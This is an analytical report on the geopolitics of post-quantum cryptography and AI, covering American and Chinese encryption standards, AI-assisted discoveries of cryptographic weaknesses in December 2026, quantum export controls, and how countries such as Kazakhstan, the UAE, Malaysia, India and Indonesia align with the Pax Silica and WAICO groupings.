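Two computers usually begin a secure connection with public-key encryption, which lets them agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. They then use that key to scramble their messages with a faster method. RSA, a widely used public-key system, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Another family of systems uses elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could quickly solve the problems behind both. NIST, the American standards institute, warned in its *Call for Proposals* that large quantum computers would completely break RSA and several other systems.

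An intelligence agency can therefore record a whole exchange, keep it for years, and recover the key once it has a good enough machine. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to a simple rule. Secrets are at risk if

*x + y > z,*

where *x* is the number of years they must stay secret, *y* is the time needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the time until someone can break it. Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 20 years, the ministry needs 5 years to change its systems, and a capable machine arrives in 12. A rival could read today's cables 8 years too early, and the last cables sent under the old system 13 years too early.

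Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less urgent to replace because nobody can use a future machine to forge one today. This may be why President Trump's June 2026 executive order requires the most important systems to replace key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole change, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

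Post-quantum cryptography, the replacement for encryption that a quantum computer could break, runs on ordinary computers, so a country can protect itself without having a quantum computer. But it needs to know that the new mathematics is sound, and most countries have too few cryptographers to judge this alone. They will have to adopt a standard that another state has chosen.

### American and Chinese standards

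The American standards came from an open competition. Many of the designers were European, and researchers anywhere could try to break the candidate designs. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke a promising one in about an hour on an ordinary computer. China is now running its own competition.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | December 2016 | February 2025 |
| Candidates published | December 2017 (69) | September 2026 (119) |
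| First standards | August 2024 | None yet |

The American dates for the call and the candidates come from NIST, and the Chinese dates come from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). China invited three kinds of algorithm, including some that the American competition did not cover, so the numbers of candidates are not directly comparable. If China took as long as the United States did to turn candidates into standards, it would finish in about May 2033.

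AI may speed this up by finding bad designs sooner. Researchers broke five of the Chinese candidates on the second day after publication, according to Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026). Within two months, researchers at universities in Finland and China had compiled 556 security findings. They credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical. A model from Z.ai contributed to 56 of the 63. These failures are a poor guide to the eventual standards, because such competitions are meant to eliminate weak designs.

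The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* reports two suggested motives, self-reliance and fear that American intelligence has hidden "back doors" in the American standards. The fear has a basis, because in 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator in which the NSA had probably planted a weakness. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents drew attention to it. The new American standards have had far more public scrutiny, and the NSA requires some of them for American secrets, which would be reckless if it knew of a flaw that others might find. A foreign government could reasonably suspect that Chinese standards contain back doors too.

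The standards do not strictly follow bloc lines either. South Korea, an American ally, chose four post-quantum algorithms of its own in January 2025. Germany's cybersecurity agency has long recommended two designs that are more conservative and are not among NIST's first standards.

### Trading with both sides

A Malaysian bank that deals with both New York and Shanghai would have to support both standards, because two computers can set up a secure connection only if they share a method. On the bank's servers, this would mostly mean installing and testing more software. Supporting both would be harder in payment cards, cars and electricity meters, because their chips have little spare memory and may stay in use for a decade or more. Manufacturers might have to certify and stock two versions of these products.

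The bank could instead use a gateway that decrypts messages arriving under one standard and re-encrypts them under the other. But the gateway would briefly hold every message in readable form, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

This would raise costs without forcing Malaysia to choose. China already has national algorithms for ordinary encryption, and foreign companies that sell to its banks and government often support them as well as international ones. Malaysia would have to choose if one power refused to connect to systems containing the other's algorithms. In November 2026 China published a draft standard on cryptography for critical infrastructure, including communications, energy, transport and finance, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). If Beijing used such rules to require Chinese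 algorithms, foreign suppliers to those industries would have to adopt them.

China could also win users by making its encryption free and easy to install, as its AI developers have done with their models. In August 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a state consortium led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, an open-source project to produce post-quantum software for Chinese power grids, banks and telephone networks (ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026)). Others could presumably use the code too.

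A country that did not fully trust either power could combine their algorithms so that an attacker had to break both. This would use more computing time but protect against a hidden flaw in either algorithm. Combining them would help less if both algorithms relied on the same kind of mathematics.

### The discoveries of December 2026

AI has made the move to post-quantum encryption more urgent without any advance in quantum hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they had always existed. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods. They plan to move their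 own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It already had a deadline of 1 January for these networks (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Its guidance directed operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use.

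Eight large American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the advice, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. A cryptographer quoted there called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) collects the guesses. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed and advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve systems are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack common elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source that one of these curves was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken when any attack on it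 works better than it should, even if the attack is still impractical.

The NSA suggests larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, so it probably does not consider RSA completely broken. If Valsorda is right, the *z* in Mosca's rule could be much smaller for elliptic-curve systems, because an attacker would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

A separate Anthropic result, published on 30 November, caused some confusion by describing a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, which underlie two of NIST's first three post-quantum standards. Anthropic reported no practical consequences for today's systems but had less long-term confidence in these lattices. Outside cryptographers judged that the work did not threaten cryptography in use, and NIST remains confident in its standards. Governments would still be wise to choose systems whose algorithms are easy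 to replace.

The pressure to move quickly favours the American standards because they are finished. A country that replaces its encryption in 2027 cannot install Chinese standards that may not exist until the 2030s. It could add them later, but its banks and ministries would already be using the American ones.

### Who learned early

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, could therefore tell journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had found the weakness to the NSA. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for moving the highest-priority systems.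 *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment.

According to Claessens's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (2026), the European Commission said it shared the American concerns and wanted to speed up its planned Quantum Act, while German officials considered shortening their deadlines. It is unclear how much the Commission or the German officials had learned before the public warning.

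Britain and the United States have shared codebreaking secrets since the Second World War, so Britain's early knowledge is better evidence of the value of that relationship than of the value of Pax Silica. The published terms of Pax Silica do not oblige the United States to warn other signatories of such a discovery. American companies such as Cloudflare also received a briefing, so a private company may have known more than some allied governments.

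A government that learns of a weakness early can repair its own systems before others know where to look, and it may be able to read the messages of those that have not repaired theirs. The NSA is responsible for both. Soghoian points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses.

The agency may soon see findings even earlier. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA has stopped the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that officials are considering limits on commercial users who want to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Such limits could make it harder for foreign cryptographers to test their countries' encryption systems with American models.

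American control of AI may thus give Washington an advantage that it would not have to use as a threat. The advantage may not last long. Anthropic cautions that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, and Chinese models have already helped find flaws in proposed standards. Knowing that a weakness exists also gives other researchers a reason to look for it.

### Export controls and partnerships

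Export controls on quantum computers resemble a technology bloc more than most of Pax Silica does. Governments would normally agree such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them. By September 2024 the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain had therefore introduced very similar national rules. The EU added quantum items to its common control list in 2025.

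The American rule covers computers according to their number of qubits and their error rate, because many error-prone qubits can be less useful than a few reliable ones. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs an export licence if its main two-qubit operation fails no more than once in 10,000 times. For 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is once in 1,000. A machine with at least 2,000 qubits needs a licence whatever its error rate. The rule also covers powerful low-temperature coolers and some other parts.

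Companies in countries with equivalent controls can usually receive these items without an individual American licence. This rewards governments for adopting the same restrictions, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for chips, but the allies helped design the quantum rules and had few sales to lose. Washington also made allowances for foreign researchers working in the United States, unlike in its order against Anthropic's models. It has been much stricter with China, blacklisting 22 Chinese quantum organisations in May 2024 and restricting American investment in Chinese quantum technology from January 2025.

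The United States also included quantum technology in the deals it signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2025, and AUKUS covers its military uses. All of these partners were already US treaty allies. The University of Exeter's *International balance of power determined by Chinese control over emerging technologies* describes a similar pattern across several technologies from 2017 to 2023, in which new arrangements against China often added to existing alliances.

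Europe depends less on the United States in quantum computing than in AI. A joint European programme has bought quantum computers from European manufacturers for sites in several countries, including Germany, Poland and Czechia. EU members are also building a shared network for quantum communication. Some cooperation with China also continues. According to *China erzielt neue Fortschritte bei internationalen Standards für Quantentechnologie* (王, 2026), an article from Chinese state media, all three international standards for quantum technology published by ISO and IEC began as Chinese initiatives. China, the United States and Canada jointly proposed a new project on measuring single-photon devices.

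### Chinese quantum links abroad

China has used satellites to share encryption keys with a few other countries. It connected Beijing and Vienna in 2017, later tested a link of about 3,800 kilometres with Russia, and in 2024 reached Stellenbosch in South Africa, almost 13,000 kilometres from Beijing. These links were demonstrations, not a regular service that the partner countries depended on.

The satellite on such a link first shares one key with Stellenbosch and another with Beijing. It then broadcasts a combination of the two, which lets Beijing work out Stellenbosch's key. An eavesdropper without either key learns nothing useful from the broadcast, but the satellite has both, so whoever controls it could read messages encrypted with the shared key. South Africa would have to trust the Chinese operator, much as a ministry using a foreign AI service has to trust the provider.

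The capacity is also small. One satellite pass over South Africa can produce about a million bits of key. The most secure method uses each bit only once, so that key would encrypt about 130 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. Ordinary encryption can protect far more data with the same key, but its security doesn't come from physics alone. For most purposes, British and American security agencies instead recommend post-quantum cryptography, which works over existing networks. A country can therefore decline a Chinese satellite link and still protect its messages.

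### Machines and parts

A quantum computer that could break common encryption would need to be far larger than today's best machines. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million qubits could break a standard RSA key within a week. Helios, one of the most accurate quantum computers, had 98 qubits when the American company Quantinuum launched it in November 2025. Experts cited by Matishak and Martin in December 2026 still expected quantum computers to remain in the research laboratory for years.

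Counting qubits may exaggerate the delay, because better methods reduce the number an attacker needs. Gidney and a colleague put that number at 20 million in 2019, so the estimate fell twentyfold in six years while assuming the same hardware quality. A small increase in size can also bring a machine under export controls. Helios's main two-qubit operation fails about 0.8 times in 1,000. At that error rate, Helios seems to fall outside the 2024 American controls, but a version with two more qubits of the same quality would fall inside them.

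Many quantum computer designs, including those of IBM and Google, have to run at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. The Finnish company Bluefors is a leading maker of the coolers they need, with competitors in Britain and the United States. The coolers use helium-3, a rare form of helium that comes mostly from the decay of tritium, which is used in nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have been the main sources. Helium-3 could become a chokepoint if demand grew, though a cooler recycles the gas, so it does not need a constant supply.

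China responded to the controls by making its own coolers. A country can also choose a different design, such as computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms. These rely mainly on lasers and vacuum equipment, which companies in several countries make, and some do not need the coldest refrigerators. Coolers are therefore a much weaker chokepoint than ASML's lithography machines.

### The case that quantum matters little yet

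No company dominates quantum computing as Nvidia dominates AI chips. Pasqal of France, IQM of Finland and Xanadu of Canada all build their own quantum computers. Customers are still experimenting with several designs, so they have little existing software to move if they change supplier. Being cut off from an American quantum cloud today would inconvenience a country's researchers, but its hospitals and tax offices would work as before.

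Quantum technology also has few proven commercial uses. Even in Chinese banking, where the government supports quantum security, adoption is limited. One large vendor had installed quantum security platforms at more than 20 financial institutions by August 2026, but only for tasks such as internal auditing and disaster recovery (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Vendors Bet Millions on Quantum Bank Security* (2026)). The banks kept the platforms out of their main payment systems for fear of delays.

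This is a good argument against expecting separate quantum blocs soon, but the field may not stay so open. IonQ, an American company, bought Britain's Oxford Ionics for about $1 billion in 2025 and took control of ID Quantique, a Swiss maker of quantum communication equipment. If one design clearly wins, the companies that make it could gain a position like Nvidia's today, and many of the most likely winners are American.

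Quantum sensors could also matter before large quantum computers do. A sensor that lets a submarine navigate without satellites is useful even to a country that has only a few of them. Countries that already share submarine technology, as the AUKUS members do, are the most likely to share such sensors.

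## What countries have done so far

Cooperation on quantum technology and membership of Pax Silica have both mostly followed older alliances. A policy change that a government probably would not have made otherwise is better evidence of alignment than a signature, and its timing helps show whether AI was the reason.

### Who has signed what

The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026. Six more had signed by November: Chile, El Salvador, Italy, Panama, Paraguay and Portugal. Of the 25 signatories other than the United States and the EU, 19 already had a mutual defence treaty with Washington.

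| Earlier tie to the United States | Signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|
| NATO | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Defence treaties in Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Philippines, South Korea |
| The Rio Treaty of 1947, a pact among American states | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay |
| No mutual defence treaty | India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |

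Most of these treaties are decades old, so the membership list is poor evidence that AI leads countries to form alliances. Not every ally has signed. Canada is only an observer, and Turkey and Thailand have not joined.

WAICO's members are less closely aligned with the United States. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the 29 founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Iran joined two weeks later. Iran, Russia, Belarus and Cuba gave up little by signing, because American export controls already kept them from buying advanced chips.

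Some countries signed only the AI Opportunity Statement. Bahrain is one of them (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*).

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (October 2026). Reuters' August report on the statement's 35 signatories also named no other country that had joined the Chinese side. Voronoi's chart *The AI Cold War* (2026) refers to "a handful" of countries in both groupings but names only Kazakhstan. It also places Vietnam on the sidelines, although Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement the month before.

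### The American warning

The reports that Washington would make countries choose come from a Reuters story by Michael Martina on 14 August 2026, which the Jerusalem Post reprinted as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. Martina had seen an undated State Department draft letter and spoken to a US official. In the draft, American officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not find out when they meant to send the letter or whether they would change it first.

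It is unclear whether they ever sent the letter. According to a commentary summarised by Caixin Global, Singapore received it in August, three months after the Trump administration assured the country that joining did not mean choosing between the two powers. Neither government has confirmed this publicly. Singapore would have had grounds to complain, because two days after the signing its digital ministry had described the declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

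The countries that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement had promised even less. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they support light regulation, joint research and investment in data centres, and hope to advance both open and closed models. The text does not prevent signatories from joining another organisation, so the draft letter would have added a condition after countries had signed.

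No member is known to have left either grouping because of the warning, but WAICO may have found it harder to recruit. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 38 WAICO members on 19 August, and the Chinese foreign ministry gave the same number in November. Pax Silica grew from 25 signatories to 27 in roughly the same period. The warning could explain the difference, but it could also be that most interested countries had joined WAICO in its first month.

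### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in June 2026. Three weeks later his government signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and opened his speech in Mandarin.

Kazakhstan's AI plans depend heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Developers built its two main Kazakh-language models on Meta's open weights. Firebird, an American company that works with Nvidia, has agreed to help build a data centre complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The government plans for 100,000 GPUs and $10 billion of investment there.

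Washington could punish Kazakhstan for joining WAICO by refusing licences for those chips, but there is no public sign that it has. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters story, Firebird's Kazakh company and two local partners signed an initial agreement for a data centre. Kazakhstan's embassy had not responded to Reuters. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the country's partnerships as dual. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did 16 other Pax Silica signatories, so its absence may not have been a penalty.

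Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, and its governments have tried to keep good relations with all the large powers since independence in 1991. AI gave them another reason to hedge. American officials have a reason to tolerate this hedging because they want Kazakh minerals.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates are the clearest case here of a country changing its policy in return for AI chips, though they had earlier resisted similar pressure over weapons. The United States had agreed to sell them 50 F-35 fighters but objected to Huawei's equipment in their telephone networks and wanted limits on how they used the planes. In December 2021 the Emirates ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France and, later that month, suspended the F-35 talks.

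Two years later, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 made a similar concession to get chips. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its relationship with American partners. G42's investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under security commitments that the US and Emirati governments supported.

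A larger deal followed in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported preliminary terms under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. The Emirates agreed to align their national security rules with American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting the technology. They would also finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

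Washington approved the chip sales gradually. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At about two kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the campus's planned power. The Emirates needed many more licences to fill the campus, which gave them a reason to keep to the terms.

AI seems to have caused this alignment. The availability of alternatives probably mattered more than the presence of American forces, who had been based in the Emirates for decades, including in 2021, when the pressure over Huawei failed. French fighters were an acceptable substitute for American ones, but G42 had no comparable substitute for Nvidia's chips.

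Washington changed how G42 chose its suppliers and how the Emirati government protected chips, but it did not end the country's other ties with China. Huawei remained a supplier to Emirati mobile networks, and in January 2024, weeks after G42's announcement, the Emirates joined BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

### Malaysia

In 2025, American officials suspected that traders were sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, and were drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The government was protecting its own supply of chips, so AI also led Malaysia to align with the United States, though on a small scale.

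The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Malaysia signed with the United States on 26 October 2025, went much further. If the United States restricts imports from another country on grounds of economic or national security, and the two governments share the concern, Malaysia has to adopt a measure with a similar effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. For example, if the United States barred a Chinese maker of data centre equipment, it could ask Malaysia to bar it too. Malaysia also has to align with American export controls and keep its companies from supplying what American companies may not.

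Malaysia accepted these terms to protect its trade. The United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19 percent and removed it from 1,711 categories. A country that used no AI might have signed for the same reason. The agreement is therefore evidence that a great power can obtain promises of alignment in exchange for access to its market, much as Germany did in the 1930s.

Those promises may not have changed much. China's commerce ministry objected to the agreement in November 2025, and Malaysian officials replied that they would act only on concerns they shared. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate, and it is unclear how much of the agreement is now in effect. Malaysia became a founding member of WAICO in July 2026.

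American and Chinese companies have continued to invest in Malaysia. Oracle has announced plans to spend $6.5 billion, Microsoft $2.2 billion, Google $2 billion and ByteDance about $2.1 billion. These sums cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. Chinese companies also use Malaysian data centres to rent Nvidia chips that they could not have imported into China. If Washington banned such rentals, Malaysia would lose Chinese customers even if its own supply of chips continued.

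### India

India was absent when the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, during a trade dispute between the two countries. Since August the United States had charged a 50 percent tariff on many Indian goods, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. In early February 2026 the two governments announced a deal that reduced the rate to 18 percent.

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration later that month at an AI summit in New Delhi. The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, presented this as "the next step" after the trade agreement, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*. India's need for AI had hardly changed between December and February, so the timing suggests that the trade dispute had kept India out until it was settled.

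In November India also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) links to competition with China. But India had started to exclude Chinese technology in 2020. In June of that year, Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash, and within weeks India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. The next year it left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials. It made both decisions for its own security, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

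India has been less accommodating about Russia. Prime Minister Narendra Modi received President Vladimir Putin in New Delhi in December 2025, when the penalty tariff was still in force. Trump said India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil as part of the February deal. Doing so would be a real change in foreign policy, but tariffs would explain it better than India's need for American chips. Indian companies depend on Nvidia and American cloud providers, and Google alone has promised $15 billion for an AI centre in the south-east of the country. But so far, the US government has not publicly made access to this technology depend on India's relations with Russia.

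### Indonesia

Indonesia became a full member of BRICS in January 2025 and joined WAICO as a founder in July 2026. In a July 2025 trade framework with the United States, it also agreed to lift restrictions on critical mineral exports to the US, which reduced a threatened tariff on Indonesia from 32 to 19 percent. The two governments signed a full agreement in February 2026, the day before the US Supreme Court's ruling.

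American companies supply much of Indonesia's AI equipment. Microsoft promised in 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in cloud services and AI there. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telephone company, had acquired about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta. The customer was INF Tech, an AI company from Shanghai, so the arrangement would be difficult to place in either bloc.

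Voronoi connects Indonesia's choice of WAICO with its nickel. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's supply, and in 2020 it banned ore exports so that companies would have to refine the nickel there. Chinese companies built most of the refineries. Their investment gives Indonesia a good reason to stay on friendly terms with China, but it came years before WAICO and had little to do with AI, since most nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries. Mineral wealth also doesn't determine which group a country joins, since Chile, which has large reserves of copper and lithium, joined Pax Silica.

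Indonesia has followed what it calls a "free and active" foreign policy since 1948. It has bought fighter aircraft from France, announced plans to buy Chinese ones and held annual military exercises with the United States. Joining WAICO fits this practice, and Indonesia has not publicly dropped an American supplier or adopted a Chinese restriction as a result. Its membership is therefore weak evidence of alignment with China.

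### What South-East Asian elites would choose

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks people across South-East Asia each year whether ASEAN, the regional association, should align with China or the United States if it had to choose. In 2026, 52 percent of the 2,008 respondents chose China and 48 percent chose the United States, which had led narrowly the year before. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* attributes the change partly to American trade policy and doubts about the United States' commitment to international rules.

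The result is close to an even split. The margin of error would be about two points either way if the sample were random, but it consists mainly of officials, academics, business people and others who follow regional politics. It may therefore be a fair guide to what governments hear from their advisers, but not to public opinion.

The question also has no neutral option. When asked in the 2024 survey how ASEAN should respond to pressure from the two powers, only about 8 percent of respondents said it should choose one of them. The rest preferred strengthening ASEAN, staying out of the rivalry or looking for other partners. According to Fulcrum, respondents in 2026 still preferred not to take sides but found this harder to sustain.

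The forced-choice question does not mention AI, and respondents probably had other things in mind. In 2026, 51.9 percent named American leadership under Trump among their governments' main geopolitical concerns, slightly more than named online scams. Differences between countries also suggest older causes. In the 2025 survey, more than 80 percent of respondents in the Philippines chose the United States, the country's treaty ally and supporter in a maritime dispute with China, while more than 70 percent in Indonesia chose China. In line with these preferences, the Philippines later joined Pax Silica and Indonesia joined WAICO. Vietnam, however, joined WAICO even though most Vietnamese respondents in 2025 preferred the United States.

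### Which countries' researchers work together

Research collaborations provide a different kind of evidence, because scientists choose them rather than diplomats. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and counts how often researchers in each pair of countries co-wrote papers and cited one another.

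Raw counts would mostly reflect size. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues and Tunisians wrote only 52. But those 52 were 15 percent of Tunisia's international papers, and the 198 were only 5 percent of Italy's. The study therefore estimates how many papers two countries would share if each kept its usual amount of collaboration and number of partners but its links were otherwise random. It then calculates

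*z = (actual papers − expected papers) / standard deviation.*

Gallo and colleagues treat a research tie between two countries as significant if, on average over five years, their number of joint papers is more than two standard deviations above what chance would produce. By that measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries in 2017–2021 and China with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan. The United States and China wrote more papers together than before, but fewer than expected from their growing output, and the shortfall increased over two decades.

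They also grouped the 30 most productive countries by the direction in which their ties had moved since 2000.

| Direction of research ties | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States and away from China | Germany, United Kingdom |
| Towards both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |
| Towards China and away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
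| Towards China, without a clear move away from the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

The groups are approximate. In a simpler comparison in the same study, Australia and Spain moved towards both powers. India's ties with the United States weakened sharply but remained significant in 2017–2021, so a country can move away from a power and still work with it closely.

These movements have been a poor predictor of what governments do. India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia have all signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, although their researchers had moved closer to China. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, is in the same group of the table as India. Shared languages, short distances and Chinese scientists working abroad are likelier explanations for the movements than political sympathy.

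The AI papers also end in 2021, a year before the United States imposed its main controls on advanced chips, so the study cannot show whether those controls have pushed researchers towards one side. It does show that scientific ties with the two powers were already diverging before the governments formed their groupings, and that several countries sided with the United States on supply chains despite closer research ties with China.
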